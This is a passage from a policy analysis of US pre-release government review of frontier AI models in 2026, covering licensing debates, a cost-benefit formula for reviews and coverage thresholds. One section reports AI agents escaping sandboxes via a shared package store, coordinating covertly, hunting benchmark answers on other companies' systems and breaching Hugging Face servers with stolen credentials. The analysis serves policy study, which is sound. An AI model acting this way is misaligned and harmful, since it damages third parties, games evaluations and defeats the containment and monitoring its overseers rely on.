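The framework did not make clear whether foreign governments could have early access. The White House partly answered this in September, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the United States test new models before UK AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the reason as "because they're American companies". Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report that draws on Politico, reports that Trump had also said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, and that the companies did not object to the request.

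It is less clear how much the request changed Anthropic's behaviour. Kommersant reports that the company limited the British institute's access to Mythos 5.1 after the White House asked. But Anthropic had launched that model on 1 September, more than three weeks before the request became public, and had reportedly withheld it from the institute then. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The White House may have made the request privately before the launch, or Anthropic may have had its own reasons for withholding the first model.

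When the administration dropped the request in October, The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could give Britain early access "without running afoul" of the administration. The phrase is a journalist's, but it implies that a company had needed the government's consent to give an ally early access to its own product. While the request was in force, it also risked removing a government tester that publishes its results, since the American government had not published results in the June cases.

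#### Later models and a less independent tester

OpenAI then released GPT‑6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Officials had held back GPT‑5.6 Sol for 13 days even though it fell below that threshold, so Astra should have been a harder case. Any review Astra went through could not have guided other developers. When Astra was released, companies were still asking how to approach the government, who would review their models and which models the framework covered, according to Axios' sources. A White House official said only that work with industry on "the implementation of the framework" was continuing.

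CAISI has also moved closer to the White House. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that its officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. White House staff might only want test results sooner, but the arrangement could make it harder for testers to report that a model is safe when the White House wants to delay it, or dangerous when the White House wants it released.

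### The Super Intelligence Force

The centre's new name comes from Trump's 29 September order that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The same day, he signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that these controls work, and to have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

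On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to take the work further, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and its vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department. The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, the task force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

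The task force has taken a firmer tone than its powers support. Its first case concerned an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during a test. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. This could partly fill the framework's gap on incidents, though the warnings would go to officials and not necessarily to the public.

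On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for a "nonbinding accord", as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it, quoting Semafor. By 31 December each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December, before any audit had begun.

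These audits also differ from pre-release review. The auditors will assess a company's controls and report to a committee of its own board, and the accord does not make any release depend on their findings. The SI Force has no known power to order an audit, delay a model or fine a company that misses a date. But some of its leaders have power through their other jobs. Michael is a senior official in the department that labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a company would probably keep that in mind when he asked for something.

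### Is this de facto licensing?

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, was among the first to call the system a form of licensing. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), he recalled arguing that the June order claimed to set up voluntary testing but really created "de facto involuntary licensing". He thought the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 had proved him right. He added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company must do to get a licence. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, made a similar complaint to Politico, describing an opaque, "almost vibes-based system" of approval, as PYMNTS reported.

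Ball complained about unknown requirements before the August framework, which mostly hasn't resolved the problem because its main terms are undefined and its text is secret. His point also shows that the word "licensing" fits only loosely. An ordinary licensing system has an application, published criteria, a decision and usually an appeal, and in June the two companies had the burden of a licence without those protections.

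Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, says the administration decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." He argues that the export controls on Anthropic keep this system in place because they serve as an implicit threat to every other developer. He worries that a president could use this discretion to give new models to the Republican National Committee before an election and not to the Democratic one, though he offers this as a hypothetical, with no evidence that it has happened. He also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and thinks Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

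His argument is weakest on OpenAI. He treats the "green light" for GPT‑5.6 as formalising government approval, although the White House denied that any permission was required or granted. He is also certain, surely rightly, that OpenAI took note of how Anthropic was treated, but OpenAI's talks with officials had begun before the export controls.

The other side can point to the order's text. The House Republican Policy Committee describes it as giving the government an "early look" at powerful models, with no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order could not have created a licensing system without a law behind it, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. This is a good argument about the order itself, but in June the Commerce Department acted under separate export-control powers, and a court can stop the government only if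 someone sues. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and its models were back within three weeks, probably sooner than a lawsuit would have ended.

So the legal position does not settle whether the framework is voluntary, and the government's treatment of a developer that refuses would be better evidence. If a company with a covered model declined the review, released the model on its planned date and suffered no penalty, that would be strong evidence that the framework is voluntary, especially if the company was already on bad terms with the administration. If officials responded to a refusal with export controls, lost contracts or a new investigation, Conner and Ball would be largely right. The government could still say that it was responding to a danger in the model, so it would matter whether it had treated an equally capable model from a cooperative company the same way.

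Neither of the June cases provides this evidence. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, so officials did not punish it for refusing a review. They say they acted because Anthropic would not fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The Mythos case comes closer, because Anthropic gave that model to about 50 organisations beyond the government's list without approval, and export controls followed within two weeks. But Amazon discovered the jailbreak in between, and nobody outside the government can say whether the jailbreak or the unapproved access mattered more.

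Waiting for a refusal may not show whether the framework is voluntary. If developers believe that refusing would hurt them, none of them will refuse, and the government will never have to punish anyone. The public would then see the same cooperative releases as it would if the companies were happy to take part. The British episode is a little more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with UK AISI for years and gained useful testing from it, yet they reportedly raised no objection when the White House asked them to stop sharing new models with it. Perhaps they didn't mind much, but their compliance suggests that a request can change what companies do even when they lose something by agreeing and no law requires them to.

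Even if no developer refuses outright, later releases could provide better evidence. OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 all came out after officials had finished the framework. For each, it would help to know when the developer submitted the model, when it had planned to launch, and whether officials had finished testing by then. A launch that went ahead on time with tests unfinished, or over a written objection, would be strong evidence against the licensing claim. Repeated delays that ended only when officials were satisfied would support it. A launch after a successful review would be weak evidence either way, because a company would do the same whether it needed a licence or had volunteered. A similar test is whether a developer has ever admitted an organisation to its partner list when officials opposed it.

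On present evidence, "de facto licensing" fairly describes June and early July, when two companies waited for officials before releasing their models widely. It plausibly also describes how early users were chosen after that, though the evidence comes mainly from two anonymous sources. It has not been shown to describe every major release since August. The White House is right that no law requires permission, but the risk of releasing a model without it is still unclear. The SI Force's deadlines may give an early indication of that risk. If one of the six companies has no auditor on 1 January, the administration's response will show how it treats a company that breaks a promise that isn't legally binding.

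## What is the case for a standing process instead of case-by-case requests?

Whether the government should have a regular review process is a separate dispute from whether the August framework is voluntary in practice. People often conflate the claim that governments should review some models before release with the claim that any such reviews should follow rules fixed in advance and applied alike to every developer. An official who wants discretion in emergencies might accept the first claim and reject the second. Someone else might doubt that reviews do much good but still prefer published rules to private phone calls, because the government is reviewing models anyway.

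Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, reports that Smith, Microsoft's president, thought officials were right to act on Fable 5 and that frontier models need to be assessed before release. But he complained that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", which made it impossible for businesses to plan.

### Why review models before release?

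Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who neither made it nor bought it. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. The developer, however, loses sales each day it delays release. A developer that considers only its own costs will therefore test less and release sooner than would be best for everyone. Lawsuits could correct some of this by making developers pay for the damage, but they come after the harm, and it may be hard to prove which model an attacker used.

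Developers don't always behave so selfishly. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public when no law required it to. However, Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), by a staff member at a business and human rights centre at New York University, argues that a voluntary system cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". That developer might be reckless, under a foreign adversary's control, or cooperative now but not later. This is convincing for American companies, but a mandatory American review would do little about a developer that publishes its weights from abroad.

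A second argument is that governments know things about threats that companies do not. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction, and secure computers among the things no private company can replicate. To test whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, testers need to know which details are dangerous, and many of those details are secret.

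This argument covers only some dangers. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide to Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise. The aide said private testers might be able to check whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

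Defenders also need time to patch the flaws that a model like Mythos can find. But delaying a release helps only if defenders have the model, or a list of the flaws, in the meantime. A month in which only officials had the model would make nobody else safer. The need for time to patch is therefore an argument for giving defenders a model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

Competition between developers is another argument for a standing process. A developer that delays a model on its own may lose customers to rivals, but a review that delays all developers equally puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with that warning but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

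*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, the president's former AI czar, objects to companies asking for help in slowing down because they don't need the government's permission to do so. He is right that any of them could wait alone. Anthropic did so with Mythos without obvious damage to its business, and by September, according to Karpf, it was winning the race. But waiting is easier for a company in the lead than for one trying to catch up, so we can infer little from Anthropic's restraint about what its rivals would do.

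### Why fix the rules in advance?

The most obvious benefit of fixed rules is predictable dates. A developer has to reserve computing capacity for a launch, and its customers have to decide whether to build products on the new model. Foreign customers need to know whether they will keep access. After Fable 5 went offline, a British lawmaker said hospitals and researchers had lost crucial technology overnight, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the episode a lesson about relying on too few suppliers. Smith told Nolan that foreigners had misread the directive. He thought officials had meant to take Fable off the market for everyone. Even so, he said, people abroad would not buy American services without "certainty of supply".

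Equal treatment matters because developers compete. If officials hold one company's model for two weeks and let a rival's through, they move customers to the rival, even if they don't mean to. Nolan points out that in June the government treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently and had not published a standard for either case.

Fixed rules would also leave less room for favours or retaliation. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department when the Commerce Department acted against it. Officials may have been thinking only of the jailbreak, but outsiders can't check this without knowing what the government would have done to a company it liked. If the same result always had the same consequence, outsiders could compare cases. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that an agency hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and that no developer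 gain or lose for reasons unrelated to its models' risks or its evaluation record. The company also suggested that the agency be allowed to act only on specific listed violations, and only by going to court.

Regular reviews could also produce more useful results. If testers run the same tests on each model at the same stage, they can tell whether the newest one is more dangerous than the last, though the tests might not give the same result twice. Testers also get better with practice. They can reuse software they built for an earlier model and will recognise failures caused by their own equipment. In a one-off review, they may spend much of their time setting up.

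OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the summer. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that working through tests before the federal framework was complete had made clear the need for "a consistent and repeatable approach". He wanted this partly so that trusted defenders would get new tools quickly enough to stay ahead of attackers.

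Case-by-case review does have the advantage of flexibility. Officials who follow a fixed list of tests might miss a new kind of danger, and developers might learn to do well on the tests without making their models safer. A timetable for pre-release reviews also would not have dealt with the Fable jailbreak, which Amazon found after the launch. A standing process would therefore need a separate route for emergencies, with limits to stop officials from calling every difficult case an emergency and going back to improvising.

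### When is a review worth the delay?

A simple calculation can show what the decision to review a model depends on. Let p be the chance that the model has a serious flaw its developer has not detected, d the chance that the review finds the flaw, and L the loss avoided if it does. Let c be the cost of each day of delay and n the number of days. The review pays when:

p × d × L > c × n

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 5%, d is 50%, L is $2 billion and c is $3 million a day. The review then avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $50 million. The delay costs that much after about 17 days, so the review is worth doing only if it takes less time than that.

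A review as long as the 13-day preview of GPT‑5.6 would be worthwhile on these numbers, but one that delayed the release by the full 30 days in the executive order would not. The table keeps p, L and c the same and changes only d and n.

| Illustrative review | Chance of finding the flaw (d) | Days of delay (n) | Expected loss avoided | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off, as long as the GPT‑5.6 preview | 50% | 13 | $50 million | $39 million |
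| One-off, 30 days | 50% | 30 | $50 million | $90 million |
| Standing process with practised testers | 70% | 10 | $70 million | $30 million |
| Standing process with rushed testers | 20% | 10 | $20 million | $30 million |

A standing process could shorten the delay because staff, secure computers and confidentiality agreements would be in place before the model arrived. It could also raise the chance of finding a flaw, for the reasons above. If that raised d to 70%, the break-even point would move from 17 days to about 23. But a short deadline can make testers miss flaws, as in the last row, and then even a quick review does more harm than good.

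The average p may be lower in a standing process, because officials who choose models one at a time can pick those that worry them most, while a fixed rule will also cover some that turn out to be harmless. In the third row, review is still worthwhile as long as p is above about 2%, so the benefit of practised testers could outweigh a fair number of unnecessary reviews.

The formula also assumes somebody fixes the flaw once testers find it. If testers can only make recommendations and the developer acts on half of them, the expected saving halves and the break-even point falls from 17 days to about eight.

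Nobody knows p, the chance that a model has a serious flaw that the developer's own tests missed. The developer can't report p because it doesn't know what its tests missed, and the government has not published the results of its June reviews. Past releases don't help much because there have been few of them. If 20 similar models had come out with no serious flaw, p could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. It would take 59 such releases in a row to show that p was below 5%, and by then developers would be selling very different models. Even a clean record might be misleading, since attackers who find a flaw have good reason to keep it secret.

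Estimates of L vary even more. They could differ by a factor of a thousand between someone who thinks the worst case is a few expensive break-ins and someone who thinks it is an engineered pandemic. If L were $20 billion instead of $2 billion, with the other numbers unchanged, a delay of more than five months would be worth it. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement about how long reviews should take.

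### Objections to regular reviews

Delay keeps useful tools from users and defenders, as OpenAI complained in June, so part of the harm is to security. Officials can reduce that harm by letting defenders use the model during the review, but GPT‑5.6 went to only about 20 companies at first, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software is unlikely to be included in such a small group. If the new model is only slightly better than the one already on sale, users lose little by waiting, though there is also less reason to delay the release.

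Many people also fear that reviews would help China. Trump called off the May version of the executive order partly for that reason. But a fixed delay doesn't accumulate from one model to the next. If every American release came 30 days late, the public would always be 30 days behind where it would have been. This holds only if the developer can keep using the model during the review. If officials stopped its engineers from using the model to build the next one, the delays would add up, and the damage could be large.

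Foreign competition also limits what a review can achieve. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, expects models from around the world, including open ones, to keep getting closer to today's frontier. Once anyone can download an equally dangerous model, withholding the American one protects nobody. Until then, a review can give defenders some time, but that time will be worth less as foreign developers catch up. OpenAI's blueprint suggested barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation. That would give foreign developers a reason to submit their models, but only if they wanted to sell to the US government.

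#### Does the government have the expertise?

A more serious objection is that the government may not be able to do the work.

 

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, points out that no agreed methods exist for measuring several of the dangers the company wants CAISI to assess, including loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it is measuring.

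The blueprint also includes deemed clearance, a rule that lets a developer release its model if CAISI misses the deadline. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. Without the rule, however, an understaffed CAISI could delay releases indefinitely, so a shortage of testers would harm developers instead of the public.

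OpenAI proposes building up CAISI first. It wants Congress to make the centre permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computers. Mandatory reviews would begin once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". This is sensible, but OpenAI does not specify who would decide when CAISI was ready. Testers also learn largely by testing, so waiting until they were fully prepared might delay mandatory reviews for a very long time.

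Officials could instead start with the danger they can measure best. The Just Security article argues that this is hacking, because a model either exploits a vulnerability or it doesn't, while people disagree much more about how to test for help with biological weapons. That is a good reason to start there, but a failed attempt proves less than a successful one, because a model that fails to break into one system may still break into another.

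#### Would a pass mislead people?

Customers may assume that a model that passes testing is safe. According to the same article, a model's behaviour can change when someone trains it further, feeds it malicious instructions or connects it to other systems, so test results apply only to the version and conditions tested. Amazon, for example, found the Fable 5 jailbreak despite all the testing before launch.

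OpenAI proposes setting clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, and requiring developers to publish the findings and how they responded. Anthropic adds that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from being sued. Otherwise, a developer might rely on a passed review for legal protection and do less testing of its own, which could leave the public worse off than having no review.

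### Who wants what?

Most of the main participants now support some kind of review before release, but they disagree about whether the law should require it and whether the government should be able to act on a bad result.

The White House wants reviews to be voluntary. In July, an official told Axios that any testing or meetings with government experts would be voluntary. Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government. They also wanted more scrutiny of models before developers use them internally, which would catch dangers that a review just before public release comes too late to prevent.

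Amodei called for the government to be able to stop a dangerous release on 10 June, two days before the directive against his own company, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In December, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had received a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

| | Should the law require testing? | What could the government do about a bad result? |
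|---|---|---|
| White House | No | Officials say the timing of a release is up to the company |
| OpenAI | Yes, by CAISI before release, once it has the capacity | Recommend changes, but not block the release |
| Anthropic | Yes, by developers, with regular checks by independent evaluators | Fine the developer or restrict its models, possibly only through a court |
| Senator Cantwell | Yes, continuously, by government and private testers | Undecided; perhaps civil or criminal penalties |

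Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in the outcome. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Stanciuc (2026) was also wary of OpenAI, writing in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Anthropic would exempt developers below certain levels of computing power and of revenue or research spending, and OpenAI wants the rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. These exemptions would protect small companies, but a newcomer that grew large enough to compete at the frontier would still face the full cost of compliance.

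#### Did OpenAI change its mind?

OpenAI already supported a legal requirement when it objected to the way officials were handling GPT‑5.6. Its blueprint, published on 3 June, called for mandatory CAISI evaluations before release. On 26 June, it warned against making the government's access process the long-term default. Its 9 September request to Congress for mandatory national safety rules was consistent with the blueprint, which Lehane referred back to that month.

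Some accounts of the September proposal are also slightly wrong. Stanciuc lists mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment among OpenAI's requests to Congress. Lehane's post describes the gate as a check OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model before using the model more widely inside the company. The September request for mandatory evaluation before release therefore comes from the blueprint, which Lehane summarised as including "common testing and independent-assessment requirements".

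The two positions are mostly consistent, because the mandatory review OpenAI wants would leave it more control than the supposedly voluntary one it went through. In June, officials influenced which customers could have GPT‑5.6, with no published standard and no deadline. Under the blueprint, the law would set a deadline for CAISI, and OpenAI would make the final decision about release.

There is still some tension between them. OpenAI's stated reason for its warning was that the process kept the best tools from users and defenders, but any review that delays a release does this to some extent. The company can reasonably reply that a short, predictable delay is worth accepting and an open-ended one is not. That reply depends on how many days of delay it would accept, which it has not said.

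OpenAI did become more willing to accept regulation in other ways. Lehane wrote that the recent jump in its models' capabilities had led the company to support some California bills it had not endorsed before. He also called for shared standards on when developers should slow down or stop. But he announced no change in the company's position on whether CAISI should be able to block a release.

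## What would a repeatable assessment have to specify?

A review is repeatable if two teams of officials given the same model would follow the same steps, apply the same standard and finish by the same date. A framework therefore has to specify which models it covers, when the review takes place, what the testers receive, who tests and who decides, what they can decide, and who learns the result.

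In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, and proposes a test of whether a review process has real rules. A developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can contest a decision, and what the public will learn.

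### Which models are covered?

The simplest threshold is based on the amount of computing used to train a model, which the developer knows before training starts. De Mooy notes that the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a rule covers a model. Engineers usually estimate training compute as six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or word fragment) of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of data takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American figure. If the developer later trains it to use software tools, and this takes another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶. A rule that counted only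 the original run would not cover this model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would cover it if the extra training counted as a "substantial modification", because the bill adds such changes to the original run, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

Compute is only a rough guide to danger, however. De Mooy calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk", because developers can arrange their training to stay under the threshold, and further training that uses little compute can add abilities without crossing it. Better algorithms also make the threshold less effective by reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If that amount halved every year, then in two years a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵.

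A threshold based on measured ability, like the one in Executive Order 14409, tracks the danger more closely. It can cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking and leave out a large one that isn't. But it is circular, because a developer has to submit its model for testing to learn whether it should. Under the order, developers can ask about a model still in development, but its abilities can change until training ends, so an early answer may be out of date by launch. This is mostly an inconvenience while the system is voluntary, but if the law required testing, a company could break it without knowing.

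Legislators can also define coverage by company. The draft Great American AI Act would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year to publish a safety framework, according to a news report on ArcaMax. A company knows its revenue, and such a rule can cover models the company never sells. But a start-up that raised billions from investors could train a frontier model before earning any revenue, and the rule would not cover it until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

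These thresholds probably work better in combination. De Mooy suggests a public screen backed by classified tests, citing export controls as a precedent. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures that brought a product under the rules, but kept its own assessment methods secret. An AI model that exceeded a published level of computing, or scored above a published mark on an open hacking test, could go to the government for a short classified test. Only a high score on that test would start the full review. Developers would then know when to come forward, which removes the circularity. Officials could also set the screen fairly low, since a false alarm would mean a few days of testing instead of a month's delay. No public account of the August framework mentions such a screen.

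### When does the review happen?

The proposals in Congress differ on when testing should happen. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would have government evaluators test models before developers deploy them, even internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. OpenAI's June blueprint also ties testing to public release, with further evaluations for some later versions.

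| Trigger | What a review could catch | Main drawback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | Dangers from models that customers may never see | Slows research, and the model may still change a lot | SAFE AI Act draft |
| Before trusted partners get the model | Flaws that partners could exploit or leak | Final safeguards may not exist yet | Executive Order 14409 |
| Before public release | Flaws in the version the public will use | Staff and partners already have the model | OpenAI's blueprint, MONITOR Act |
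| After a major update | New abilities and weakened safeguards | Someone has to define "major" | OpenAI's blueprint |

#### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest example of what a check at release would miss. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model mainly responsible for the break-in, "Internal Model 1", as comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol.

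The models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that mostly had no internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package store that many sandboxes shared. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. Over the following weeks, agents turned the store into a message board and found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed both problems in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using the board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

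In early July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests. The people in charge of the response had not understood what the board was for. By 8 July the agents had built another one.

ExploitGym, the test that led to the break-in, requires a model to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents searched other companies' systems for solutions. On 10 July one found exposed Hugging Face login credentials and shared them. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face disclosed the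 intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

A review before release, whether to the public or to trusted partners, would not have covered Internal Model 1. A review before internal use might not have prevented the harm either, because the harm happened during a test of the model's hacking ability, which is the sort of test such a review would consist of. A framework that covers internal use therefore also needs rules for the tests themselves, such as how isolated the computers must be, what monitoring must run, and who can stop the test.

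OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning to these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, though hindsight may have influenced that estimate. The company now requires such monitoring when models at GPT‑5.6 Sol's level or above use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A government could make rules like these a general standard.

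GPT‑5.6 Sol, which had gone on general release on 9 July after CAISI's tests, was also involved. Agents running on it with fewer safeguards than customers get then reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. In later experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. So a review of the finished product may reveal little about how the same model behaves inside the company.

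OpenAI's blueprint, which predates the break-in, gives a partial answer. Outside assessors would periodically examine each leading developer, including its "highly capable internal deployments" and its monitoring. The timing of a visit would matter, because an assessor might have asked about the message board in June but would have found nothing in April.

#### Open-weight and foreign models

The August framework leaves out open models and, according to Axios, states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that open models did not yet match the best American products.

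That gap in ability is a weak reason to exempt open models. If the framework covers only models above a capability threshold, it already leaves out weaker ones, so a separate exemption would affect only open models dangerous enough to be covered. Checking those models before release is more important than checking closed ones, because the developer can't recall the weights if testers find a problem later. Testers should also judge an open model by its abilities without safeguards, since people who download it can often train the safeguards away.

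A better argument for the exemption is that defenders need open models. While Hugging Face was fighting off the intrusion, its response team tried a model whose guardrails against hacking hindered the work, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders everywhere should have broad access to AI. But attackers can use the same open model. The episode also supports giving more defenders vetted access to model versions with fewer guardrails, which would have solved Hugging Face's problem without publishing any weights.

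Foreign developers are a separate problem from open weights, though people often confuse the two because many of the best open models are Chinese. A voluntary American review can do little about foreign developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said such a review was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. Officials have considered other measures, including letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Such rules can work after a model's release because they apply to the people who use it. The government can also test foreign models once they are public, as CAISI did with GLM‑5.2 in July.

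Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that exempting open models from review could give Chinese open-source companies a boost. That could happen if customers grew tired of waiting for reviewed American models. However, reviewing American open models but not Chinese ones would give Chinese developers a different advantage. A short review limited to the most capable American open models would keep that advantage small.

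#### Changes after release

OpenAI's blueprint doesn't suggest where to set its thresholds for re-evaluating later versions. Officials could base them on the amount of extra training, or on how much a model's scores rise on a fixed set of tests. Neither method would detect changes to the instructions or software around the model. OpenAI's 100-fold result suggests that these can matter a great deal, so new tools, wider permissions and weaker safeguards should probably count as major updates too. Changes that only tighten safeguards could go ahead at once and be tested afterwards, so that the rule doesn't delay security fixes.

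De Mooy also warns that checks on individual models miss dangers that arise when many agents work together. The Hugging Face agents divided up the work and shared what they found, which took them further than any one was likely to get alone. If a developer plans to let thousands of agents cooperate, testers need to examine them as a group.

### What do testers receive, and how do they protect it?

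Testers need at least two versions of the model. One is the near-final version that officials reportedly asked for in August. The other is a version without safeguards, which would show what someone could do with the model if they stole it or found a complete jailbreak. No account of the framework mentions versions without safeguards.

The developer should also record a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do. Anyone with the code can then check that the developer is selling the model the government tested. The rules also need to specify whether the review period restarts if the developer changes the model during the review.

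Deciding where the model runs is harder. If it runs on government computers, the weights leave the developer's control. If it runs on the developer's servers, the company's logs may contain the government's classified questions. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, advises developers to plan for security clearances and for how to protect their intellectual property during a review. Company staff with clearances could install the model on isolated government machines and delete it after the review. The secure storage and access logs in the August framework would fit either arrangement.

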